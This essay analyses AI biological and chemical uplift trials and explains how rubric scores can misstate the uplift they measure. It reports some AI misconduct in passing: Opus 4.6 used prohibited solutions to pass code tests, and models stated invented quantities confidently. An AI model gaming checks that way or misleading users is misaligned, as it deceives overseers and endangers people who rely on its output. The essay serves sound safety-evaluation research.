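*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial by OpenAI. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience took part, along with 50 students. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4, its language model at the time, as well. Everyone did five research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and most finished in about three.

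Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. An expert who did not know which volunteers had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on three measures:

- accuracy, meaning whether the answer included all the key steps
- completeness, meaning whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps
- innovation, meaning whether it contained new approaches

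A second expert then confirmed the scores, and an automatic grader checked them again.

With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran, and GPT-4 did not save time. The biologists used a special version that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The trial therefore can't show that experts benefit more from AI than students do.

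OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift in the accuracy of "biological threat creation". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned that this description may overstate the results, since the volunteers only had to identify key pieces of information. OpenAI notes that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports its uplift trials in the system cards it publishes with new models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes a 2025 trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, with or without Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other AI companies it compared.

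The table shows Anthropic's trials of three models released in 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Mythos Preview (April) and Claude Mythos 5 (June).

| Task | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocol | 10 with Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview, 6 with internet only | On average 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview |
| Biological scenario | 10 with Mythos Preview | No plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
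| Biological scenario | 5 teams of three with Mythos 5 | No plan free of critical gaps |
| Chemical scenario | 7 with Mythos 5, 3 with internet only | Moderate uplift |

The protocol trial has the most detailed scoring. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, then scored it on a 96-point rubric. The rubric includes 18 "critical-failure gates", each an error that would by itself make the protocol fail. Anthropic would consider the result notable if volunteers with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Those with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

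Outside experts graded the scenarios. In the June trials, Anthropic used a scale from 0 (help no better than a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relies on experts probing the model and on a tabletop exercise. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Every team had the model, so the scores can't show how much it added. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but that opinion was untested. The card says Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1.

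The most recent trial in these cards with an internet-only group is therefore the June chemical trial, where that group had only three people.

### Using the AI's answer is not exploitation

A surgical trainee who can operate only while a tutor gives instructions has not learned to operate. But an uplift trial measures what a person can do with the AI, and a real misuser would have the AI too. Copying a correct answer from the AI therefore counts as a real gain, even if the volunteer can't explain the answer.

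Exploitation starts when a volunteer earns points for work that would not help carry out the task. Suppose two volunteers hand in AI-written plans with the same headings and the same number of steps. The first plan would work, but the second contains an invented figure that would ruin the result. If the graders give both plans full marks, at least some of the second volunteer's points do not reflect an ability to carry out the task.

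The control group's score is supposed to measure what people can do without the AI. If someone in that group secretly copies a correct answer from a chatbot, the points they earn don't measure that, although the same answer would be legitimate in the AI group.

How much real ability a point reflects also depends on who would use the plan. An expert may spot the invented figure and replace it, while a beginner would follow it. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

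### How hollow points distort the result

If exploitation means the average number of hollow points per volunteer, then

measured uplift = true uplift + exploitation in the AI group − exploitation in the control group

In a hypothetical trial, the AI group averages 13 points and the control group 8, so the AI seems to add 5 points. If the AI group earned 3 of its points without gaining the ability, and the control group 1, the scores that reflect ability are 10 and 7, and the true gain is 3.

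The bias reverses when the control group has more hollow points, meaning points earned without gaining the ability. Suppose the AI group scores 13 with 1 hollow point, and the control group scores 8 with 3. The measured gain is 5, but without the hollow points the scores are 12 and 5, so the true gain is 7 and the trial understates it by 2.

Hollow points, which trainees earn without gaining the ability being tested, cancel out if both groups have the same number of them. If they make up the same percentage of each group's score, the measured gain is too large, because the higher-scoring group has more of them. For example, if the groups score 13 and 8 and a fifth of each score is hollow, the useful scores are 10.4 and 6.4, and the true gain is 4 instead of 5.

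The scores give only the measured uplift, which isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies. The problem is worse in small groups. In a control group of three, one person who earns 3 points without gaining the ability raises the group's average by a full point.

A company that overestimates uplift may restrict a model that biologists could use for good purposes, while one that underestimates it may release a model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI considers missing a real danger potentially much worse than a false alarm.

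### Covering the rubric without a workable plan

A plan can include most of the items on a rubric and still fail. Anthropic's protocol trials document this. Anthropic reported both the share of rubric points and the number of critical failures for three models:

| Model | Share of rubric points | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 |
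| Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 |

Volunteers with Opus 4 earned half the points, even though their protocols contained more than eight critical failures on average. Those with Opus 4.6 earned almost the same share of points with about two fewer failures, so the points didn't reflect most of the improvement.

Some of the points still have value, because a correct step remains useful if somebody later fixes the rest of the protocol. Nothing suggests that the volunteers were trying to game the rubric, although people can exploit a scoring system without meaning to.

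The table does not reliably show which model helps most. Results improve with each extra day allowed, so the deadlines could explain the ranking. Mythos Preview's result is harder to explain this way, because its volunteers had three days and made fewer critical failures than the Opus 4.5 group, which had four.

Scoring rules can limit this kind of exploitation. In OpenAI's study, a volunteer who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. If a task has ten one-point steps, each dependent on the one before, an answer that omits only the second step earns 9 points by simple addition but 1 point under OpenAI's rule. The stricter score better reflects whether the plan would work as written, but it may understate the danger, since a misuser could look up the missing step.

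Volunteers' opinions of how much the AI helped them are even less reliable than rubric points. The five teams in the Mythos 5 scenario trial reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

### Long and fluent answers

Language models make long answers easy to write, and rubrics tend to reward detail. OpenAI reported that volunteers with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details. It warned that this might explain their higher completeness scores, because people searching the internet don't always write down every relevant detail they find.

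In that case, the two groups may have known the same amount. A control volunteer who found a detail but didn't record it gets no credit for knowing it, which inflates the measured uplift just as a hollow point in the AI group would. The biologists' gain in completeness was 0.82 points out of 10, so a fairly small difference in note-taking could account for all of it.

Hiding from graders which volunteers had the AI doesn't solve this, because the extra detail earns points under the rubric no matter who wrote it. Long, list-like answers may also reveal who had the AI.

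The amount of detail in an answer can affect its score, as a test of models working alone shows. On a long written virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the earlier Opus 4.7's 0.82 and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributes the lower score to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often skipped small sub-steps that the rubric rewards, and does not believe the model had become less capable.

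If Anthropic is right, some of the older model's points did not reflect real capability. But the test is meant to help show whether a model could assist people with only basic technical training, who are the most likely to need the small sub-steps. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect a real loss of usefulness to them. Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.81, just above the threshold.

Fluent writing could also earn points by sounding right. Experts have warned of this but have not measured it in these trials. Experts who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful on subjects they knew least about, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemical tasks found that it stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. The only way to tell them apart was to work out the quantities independently, which a busy grader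 might not do.

The outside graders of the Mythos Preview scenarios, however, found technical gaps even in the highest-rated plans. They also noticed that the model had elaborated volunteers' unworkable ideas without questioning them. This gives a volunteer a longer, more polished plan that still won't work. Specialist graders can catch this if they check the substance, but none of these trials measured how much good prose alone raises a score.

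### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A trial could use multiple-choice questions to avoid rewarding long answers, but volunteers can then earn points by guessing. The expected score from guessing is easy to calculate, but the claim that guessing distorts uplift trials is a conjecture.

Suppose a test has 20 questions with four options each. Control volunteers know 8 answers and guess the other 12, getting 3 of those right on average, for a score of 11. Volunteers with the AI know 16 answers or can get them from the AI, and guess the other 4, for an average score of 17. The measured uplift is 6 questions, but the true uplift is 8.

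The formula gives the same result, 8 + 1 − 3 = 6. People who know less guess on more questions, so guessing mostly helps the control group and makes the AI look less useful than it is. With four options, the measured difference is only three-quarters of the true one.

The bias could be in the opposite direction if the wrong options are easy to rule out and the AI does this better than people do. The AI would then choose correct answers without providing any knowledge that a person could use.

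OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols as open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a change that companies need to document well. Open-ended questions make lucky guesses much less likely, but they bring back the problem of graders rewarding length and fluency.

### Unintended solutions to automatically checked tasks

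A program often grades computer tasks by checking whether the submitted code runs fast enough or passes a set of tests. It may accept solutions that the designers did not want.

This is documented for AI models working alone. In two subtasks of a test of speeding up code, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly prohibited. Anthropic found this by having Claude analyse the results, and had already found the same problem with Opus 4.5 by reading records of what the model did.

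In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that one of its automatic biology tests may reject some valid designs and pass others that would not work. It still reports the results but plans to drop the test, which is sensible because errors in both directions make even a rising score hard to interpret.

Volunteers in uplift trials may benefit from such loopholes, but this is only a conjecture. A volunteer might ask the AI for code that passes the checks and submit whatever comes back. If the code breaks a rule, a volunteer with little programming experience is unlikely to notice, and would then exploit the score without meaning to. Anthropic's staff reported a related problem in ordinary work, complaining that Opus 4.6 missed the effects of changes that the tests didn't cover.

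This kind of exploitation would probably be more common in the AI group, so it would exaggerate uplift. Control volunteers can find loopholes too, but they have to think of them themselves or come across them online.

### Breaking the rules for a bonus

Volunteers who receive a bonus for high scores have a reason to break the study's rules. For the control group, the obvious way is to use a chatbot secretly. To prevent this, OpenAI told the control group that any use of generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them. Staff confiscated the biologists' phones, and a proctor in the room watched their screens.

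These precautions amount to a warning that volunteers might cheat, not evidence that anyone did. The role of a bonus is a conjecture.

In the invented trial with scores of 13 and 8, suppose that 3 of the control group's points came from secret AI use and that the AI group had no hollow points. The true gain would be 13 − 5 = 8, but the measured gain would be 5. A company could then wrongly conclude that its model adds little, because the control group had used AI too.

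Secret AI use in the control group is a greater danger when volunteers are used to having AI. About half the students in OpenAI's study used language models every day, while very few of the biologists did. The more obvious explanation for the students' smaller gain is that those given GPT-4 had the ordinary version, which refused some of their requests. Secret use by students in the control group could also have contributed, but there is no evidence of it.

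If volunteers in the AI group broke the rules, for example by working past the time limit or getting help from a specialist, their scores would rise and researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the AI.

### What published reports need to include

A reader can look for hollow points only if the company explains how it awarded the points. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI companies' reports often leave out basic details of their methods. With advice from 23 experts, they drew up STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Several of its questions bear directly on exploitation:

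- Does the report give an example question and answer?
- How did the testers create the grading criteria and check their quality?
- Who were the graders, and how often did they agree?
- If a program did the grading, did anyone compare its scores with those of human or other automatic graders?
- How did conditions differ between the people and the AI?

OpenAI's study answers some of these questions well, since it describes the graders and the three measures. But its second expert confirmed the first one's scores, which is weaker evidence than two experts scoring separately. A person who sees a score of 7 may accept it even if they would have given a 5.

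Test conditions matter for Anthropic's cards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimates that in a test comparing models with human specialists, the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the comparison understates what the model could do. The different deadlines in the protocol trials create a similar problem for comparisons between models.

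Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. This is a good compromise for rubrics, because a published rubric could show a misuser what a complete plan contains.

STREAM rates how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could answer every question and still use a rubric that gives half its points to plans that would fail. The checklist is also designed mainly for tests of models working alone and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

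### Coding activity and finished software

Software development lets us compare activity with results outside a trial. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

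A trial that scored volunteers on the amount of code they wrote would therefore suggest a much larger benefit than one that counted finished products. This gap between proxy and outcome doesn't prove that anyone was gaming a measure. Programmers may write code faster but take as long as before to test it, review it and decide what to build. The extra code may also improve existing products without leading to a new release.

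Programmers' own estimates are another weak proxy. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity, and the answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent. It also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, found that they had misunderstood the question or became more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a final count of zero. The corrections may well be right, but Anthropic followed up only on the optimistic answers, so the procedure could only lower the count.

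Anthropic also writes that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined, measurable tasks, an effect it knows best from software engineering. It therefore gives less weight to impressive test results when judging whether Mythos 5 could replace scarce experts. That caution is reasonable, but how much to discount a score is a matter of judgement until someone also measures the real outcome.

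## Laboratory uplift trials and checks for score exploitation

One way to measure the real outcome is to give volunteers a laboratory and see whether they can do the work. A busy grader might give points to a fluent plan that contains an invented quantity, but following that plan won't keep cells alive. Researchers have run such laboratory trials with beginners and harmless materials.

### A trial with 153 novices

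*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The models were the leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

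Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants got goals but no instructions, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence. The table also shows how many people reached a partial milestone for each task. The success rates for DNA, virus and RNA are derived from the published differences and ratios.

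| Task | Milestone, internet | Milestone, AI | Success, internet | Success, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Core sequence | – | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference in success at growing cells is close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025), but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

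So few people finished the core sequence that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36 percent of the time.

Hong and colleagues therefore added an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. A modest benefit is the most reasonable reading. The researchers warn against treating the figure as a worst case, since both AI models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

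AI seems to help beginners more on computer-based tasks than on hands-on laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They caution against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. The gap would fit the idea that some points scored on computer tasks don't reflect real skill, but it would also fit the simpler idea that people can't learn manual skills quickly from a chatbot.

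### Who judged success

Staff measured most results with laboratory instruments and compared them with thresholds. For the RNA task and part of the DNA task, participants submitted their own data and staff checked it. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Two coordinators who did know collected the samples but took no part in the assessment. The independent committee's only role was to decide who had attended enough sessions for the secondary analysis.

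The researchers changed some thresholds. After the trial ended, they lowered the target for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little of one material. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favour either.

The change probably explains why 14 people in the AI group succeeded at producing the virus but only 10 reached the supposedly easier milestone. At least four passed the final test without reaching the milestone, which measured something different and kept its original threshold. Even with good instruments, the results depend on what researchers choose to measure and where they set the threshold.

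### Credit for partial progress

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

However, eight of the 22 steps don't require a participant to get anything right. Four are self-reported starts, three are requests for materials that may be wrong, and one is an attempt to grow cells that produced no valid result. The AI group first requested DNA materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at a similar rate, and the models often suggested the wrong ones.

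Helping people start a task is a real benefit, because they can't finish it otherwise. But a trial that gave points for every step would partly reward activity. The 21 leads are also not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards all the earlier ones.

The DNA task shows how much the choice of endpoint can matter. More people in the AI group reached the milestone, but slightly more in the internet group finished. Chance could explain both differences, but a company that reported only the milestone would have reported uplift.

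### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days and up to two attempts to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model.

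On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four, respectively. (The text reports only one extra success in the internet group, but the results table shows two, which matches the total.) A chemical test then confirmed the protein for two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group.

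One person in each group had therefore passed every daily check without making any detectable protein. The checks mainly tested whether the bacteria had grown overnight, which they can do without producing the protein. If the trial had used only these checks, it would have counted seven successes instead of five.

With ten participants, a difference of one person is no evidence of uplift. Experts also helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt. If one group gets stuck more often, it receives more help, which narrows the gap the trial is meant to measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this help may have made the task look easier for people without AI than it really was.

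### What a working result leaves open

While designing the pilot, the Los Alamos team tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch participants and talk to them. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A written plan with this instruction could still earn points if the grader didn't know the machine. The main advantage of a physical test is that such a mistake shows up immediately.

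Participants in a physical test can still get help from staff or a banned AI tool. In the eight-week trial, four people in the internet group admitted to using AI at least once, although the researchers had blocked it on the study's devices. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

Unlimited attempts let people succeed by luck. A real misuser could keep trying too, so such a success still counts, but a trial should report how many attempts it took. Hong and colleagues report a median of three attempts with AI and four without for growing cells.

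Neither trial counted safe handling towards success. Carelessness that has few consequences with harmless material could injure someone working with a dangerous agent and end the attempt. The trials may therefore overstate what a careless participant could do with such an agent, much as a surgical simulator without bleeding overstates the skill of a trainee who skips the final check for bleeding.

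Harmless stand-ins can also reward different skills from those the real task requires. Hospital staff who had practised with a salt solution that was easy to prepare wrongly learned that one person could prepare an emergency drug, when the real drug needed several people. Similarly, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so someone who passed every task might still be unable to do the whole job.

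### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" and recommends using graders who don't know which group produced an answer. Researchers should remove identifying information, put the answers in random order, train the graders together and measure how well they agree.

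It also recommends recording participants' screens and interviewing them afterwards to find out how the AI affected their work. It further recommends listing in advance the ways a trial could go wrong and how to detect them. Score exploitation would fit well on that list.

The guidelines don't cover penalties for critical errors, unannounced variants of a task, or a group that sees the rubric. They also don't recommend having someone carry out a written plan or scoring a participant's method separately from the result. The case for these checks is inferred from surgery and aviation. But nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines produce better evidence, either.

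### Penalties for critical errors

The total score on the RobotiX simulator left out damage to the blood vessel. The Yale residents, by contrast, trained to an error-based benchmark and made far fewer errors on patients. Graders in a trial of written plans could likewise withhold full marks from any plan with an error that would make it fail, regardless of its other points. Anthropic's protocol trials already count such errors.

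This method mainly requires specialists' time. They have to agree on the list of errors before the trial and then check every plan against it. Checking 50 plans for 18 errors takes 900 judgements, or 1,800 if two graders work separately.

A strict rule can also hide a real difference. If volunteers without AI average eight critical errors and those with it average four, every plan in both groups might still contain at least one, and the trial would then report no uplift. Reporting the average number of critical errors alongside the pass rate would show the difference. Graders also need to consider who would use the plan, because an expert might easily fix an error that would stop a beginner.

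### Blinded ratings of the method

Grading only the result of a laboratory trial can miss how a participant achieved it, just as grading only how softly an aircraft lands will miss that the pilot touched down with the engines still producing power. Raters could watch recordings and note whether a success depended on a lucky mistake, help from staff, or a shortcut that would fail with the real material. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, ideally with several observers working independently.

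Rating everything would be impractical in a long trial. The 153 novices attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. Even a random 2 percent sample would take one rater about 450 hours.

Raters are also hard to keep from knowing who has AI, because participants read from chatbots and photograph their work for the chatbots to see. Showing raters only the hands and the bench would help. Raters may also mark people down for unusual methods that work. The experienced robotic surgeons who moved their instruments out of view lost points for doing so, though it may have reflected skill. Raters in an uplift trial should therefore judge whether the method would work again, since a misuser has no need to look professional.

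### An unannounced variant of the task

In the Delft experiment, pilots who always knew during practice which failure was coming did far worse in the final test than pilots whose practice had varied. An uplift trial could test for the same weakness by changing the task partway through, such as by making a listed material unavailable. If the AI group's average score falls from 13 to 9 and the control group's from 8 to 7, the AI group's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2, which would mean that some of the original lead came from answers that suited only the expected version of the task.

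Participants should keep their AI access during the variant, because someone misusing AI would have it too. The researchers have to write a second task, check that it is about as hard as the first, and replace it once its details become known.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest limited time, missing materials or mislabelled samples as barriers that people without AI might find hard to diagnose. Such barriers make a task more demanding, but choosing them because the control group will struggle can produce the uplift that the trial is supposed to measure. It would be fairer to choose problems that a real user would probably meet.

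Participants should also know the grading criteria in advance, so that only the circumstances surprise them. Suppose graders secretly require a cost estimate in every plan. A capable volunteer who took "plan" to mean only the technical steps would lose points for misreading the task. The hidden requirement would also give extra points to volunteers whose AI routinely adds cost estimates unasked.

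### Carrying out or explaining the plan

The Yale researchers observed their residents in real operations as well as scoring them on the simulator. The equivalent for a written trial is to have participants carry out their plans, which is only acceptable if the task is harmless. This check takes the most resources, as the eight-week trial shows. It can also fail if almost nobody succeeds, because both groups then look equally incapable.

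A good plan can fail because the participant carries it out badly, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the written score overstated the plan's quality. Having a skilled technician carry out each plan exactly as written would separate the quality of the plan from the participant's manual skill. The technician would have to leave mistakes uncorrected, or bad plans would succeed.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. This would show where people with good plans get stuck, but it requires more tests and participants.

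Asking people to explain their plans takes much less time. Interviewing 100 participants for half an hour each takes 50 hours. An interviewer can ask why a quantity has a certain value or what the participant would do if a step failed. But confident talkers may do well without being able to do the work, and someone who can't explain a correct AI answer can still use it. A poor explanation is therefore a reason to examine the plan more closely, not to lower the score.

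### A group that sees the rubric

The McGill students improved on the measurements their AI tutor coached but removed tumour more slowly. To find out how far a rubric's scores respond to this kind of coaching, a trial could show it to some participants, chosen at random from both groups. Here are invented averages for the four resulting groups:

| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
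| Internet only | 8 | 10 |
| Internet and AI | 13 | 13.5 |

Seeing the rubric raises scores by 2 points among people without AI and by half a point among people with it. This shrinks the AI group's lead from 5 points to 3.5, so up to 1.5 points of the original lead may come from the AI telling people what graders like to see.

That part of the lead may still reflect real skill. People learn something useful from a rubric that lists the essential steps, just as students also learned from the McGill tutor to damage less healthy tissue. To tell whether skill improved, the researchers would need a second measure that the rubric doesn't reveal, such as whether the plan works. If the rubric raises scores but no more plans work, the extra points probably don't reflect real skill.

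This check needs many more people. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group, so four groups would total about 300. Even that may be too few, because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself.

For dangerous subjects, researchers can't safely show anyone a rubric that describes a complete plan. They could run the check on a harmless task with the same style of grading, though a rubric that resists coaching on one task may not on another. Under the guidelines, researchers should also publish their rubrics, which lets outsiders examine the grading. But future participants could then study the rubric, and future AI models could learn from it, so the next trial would need a new one.
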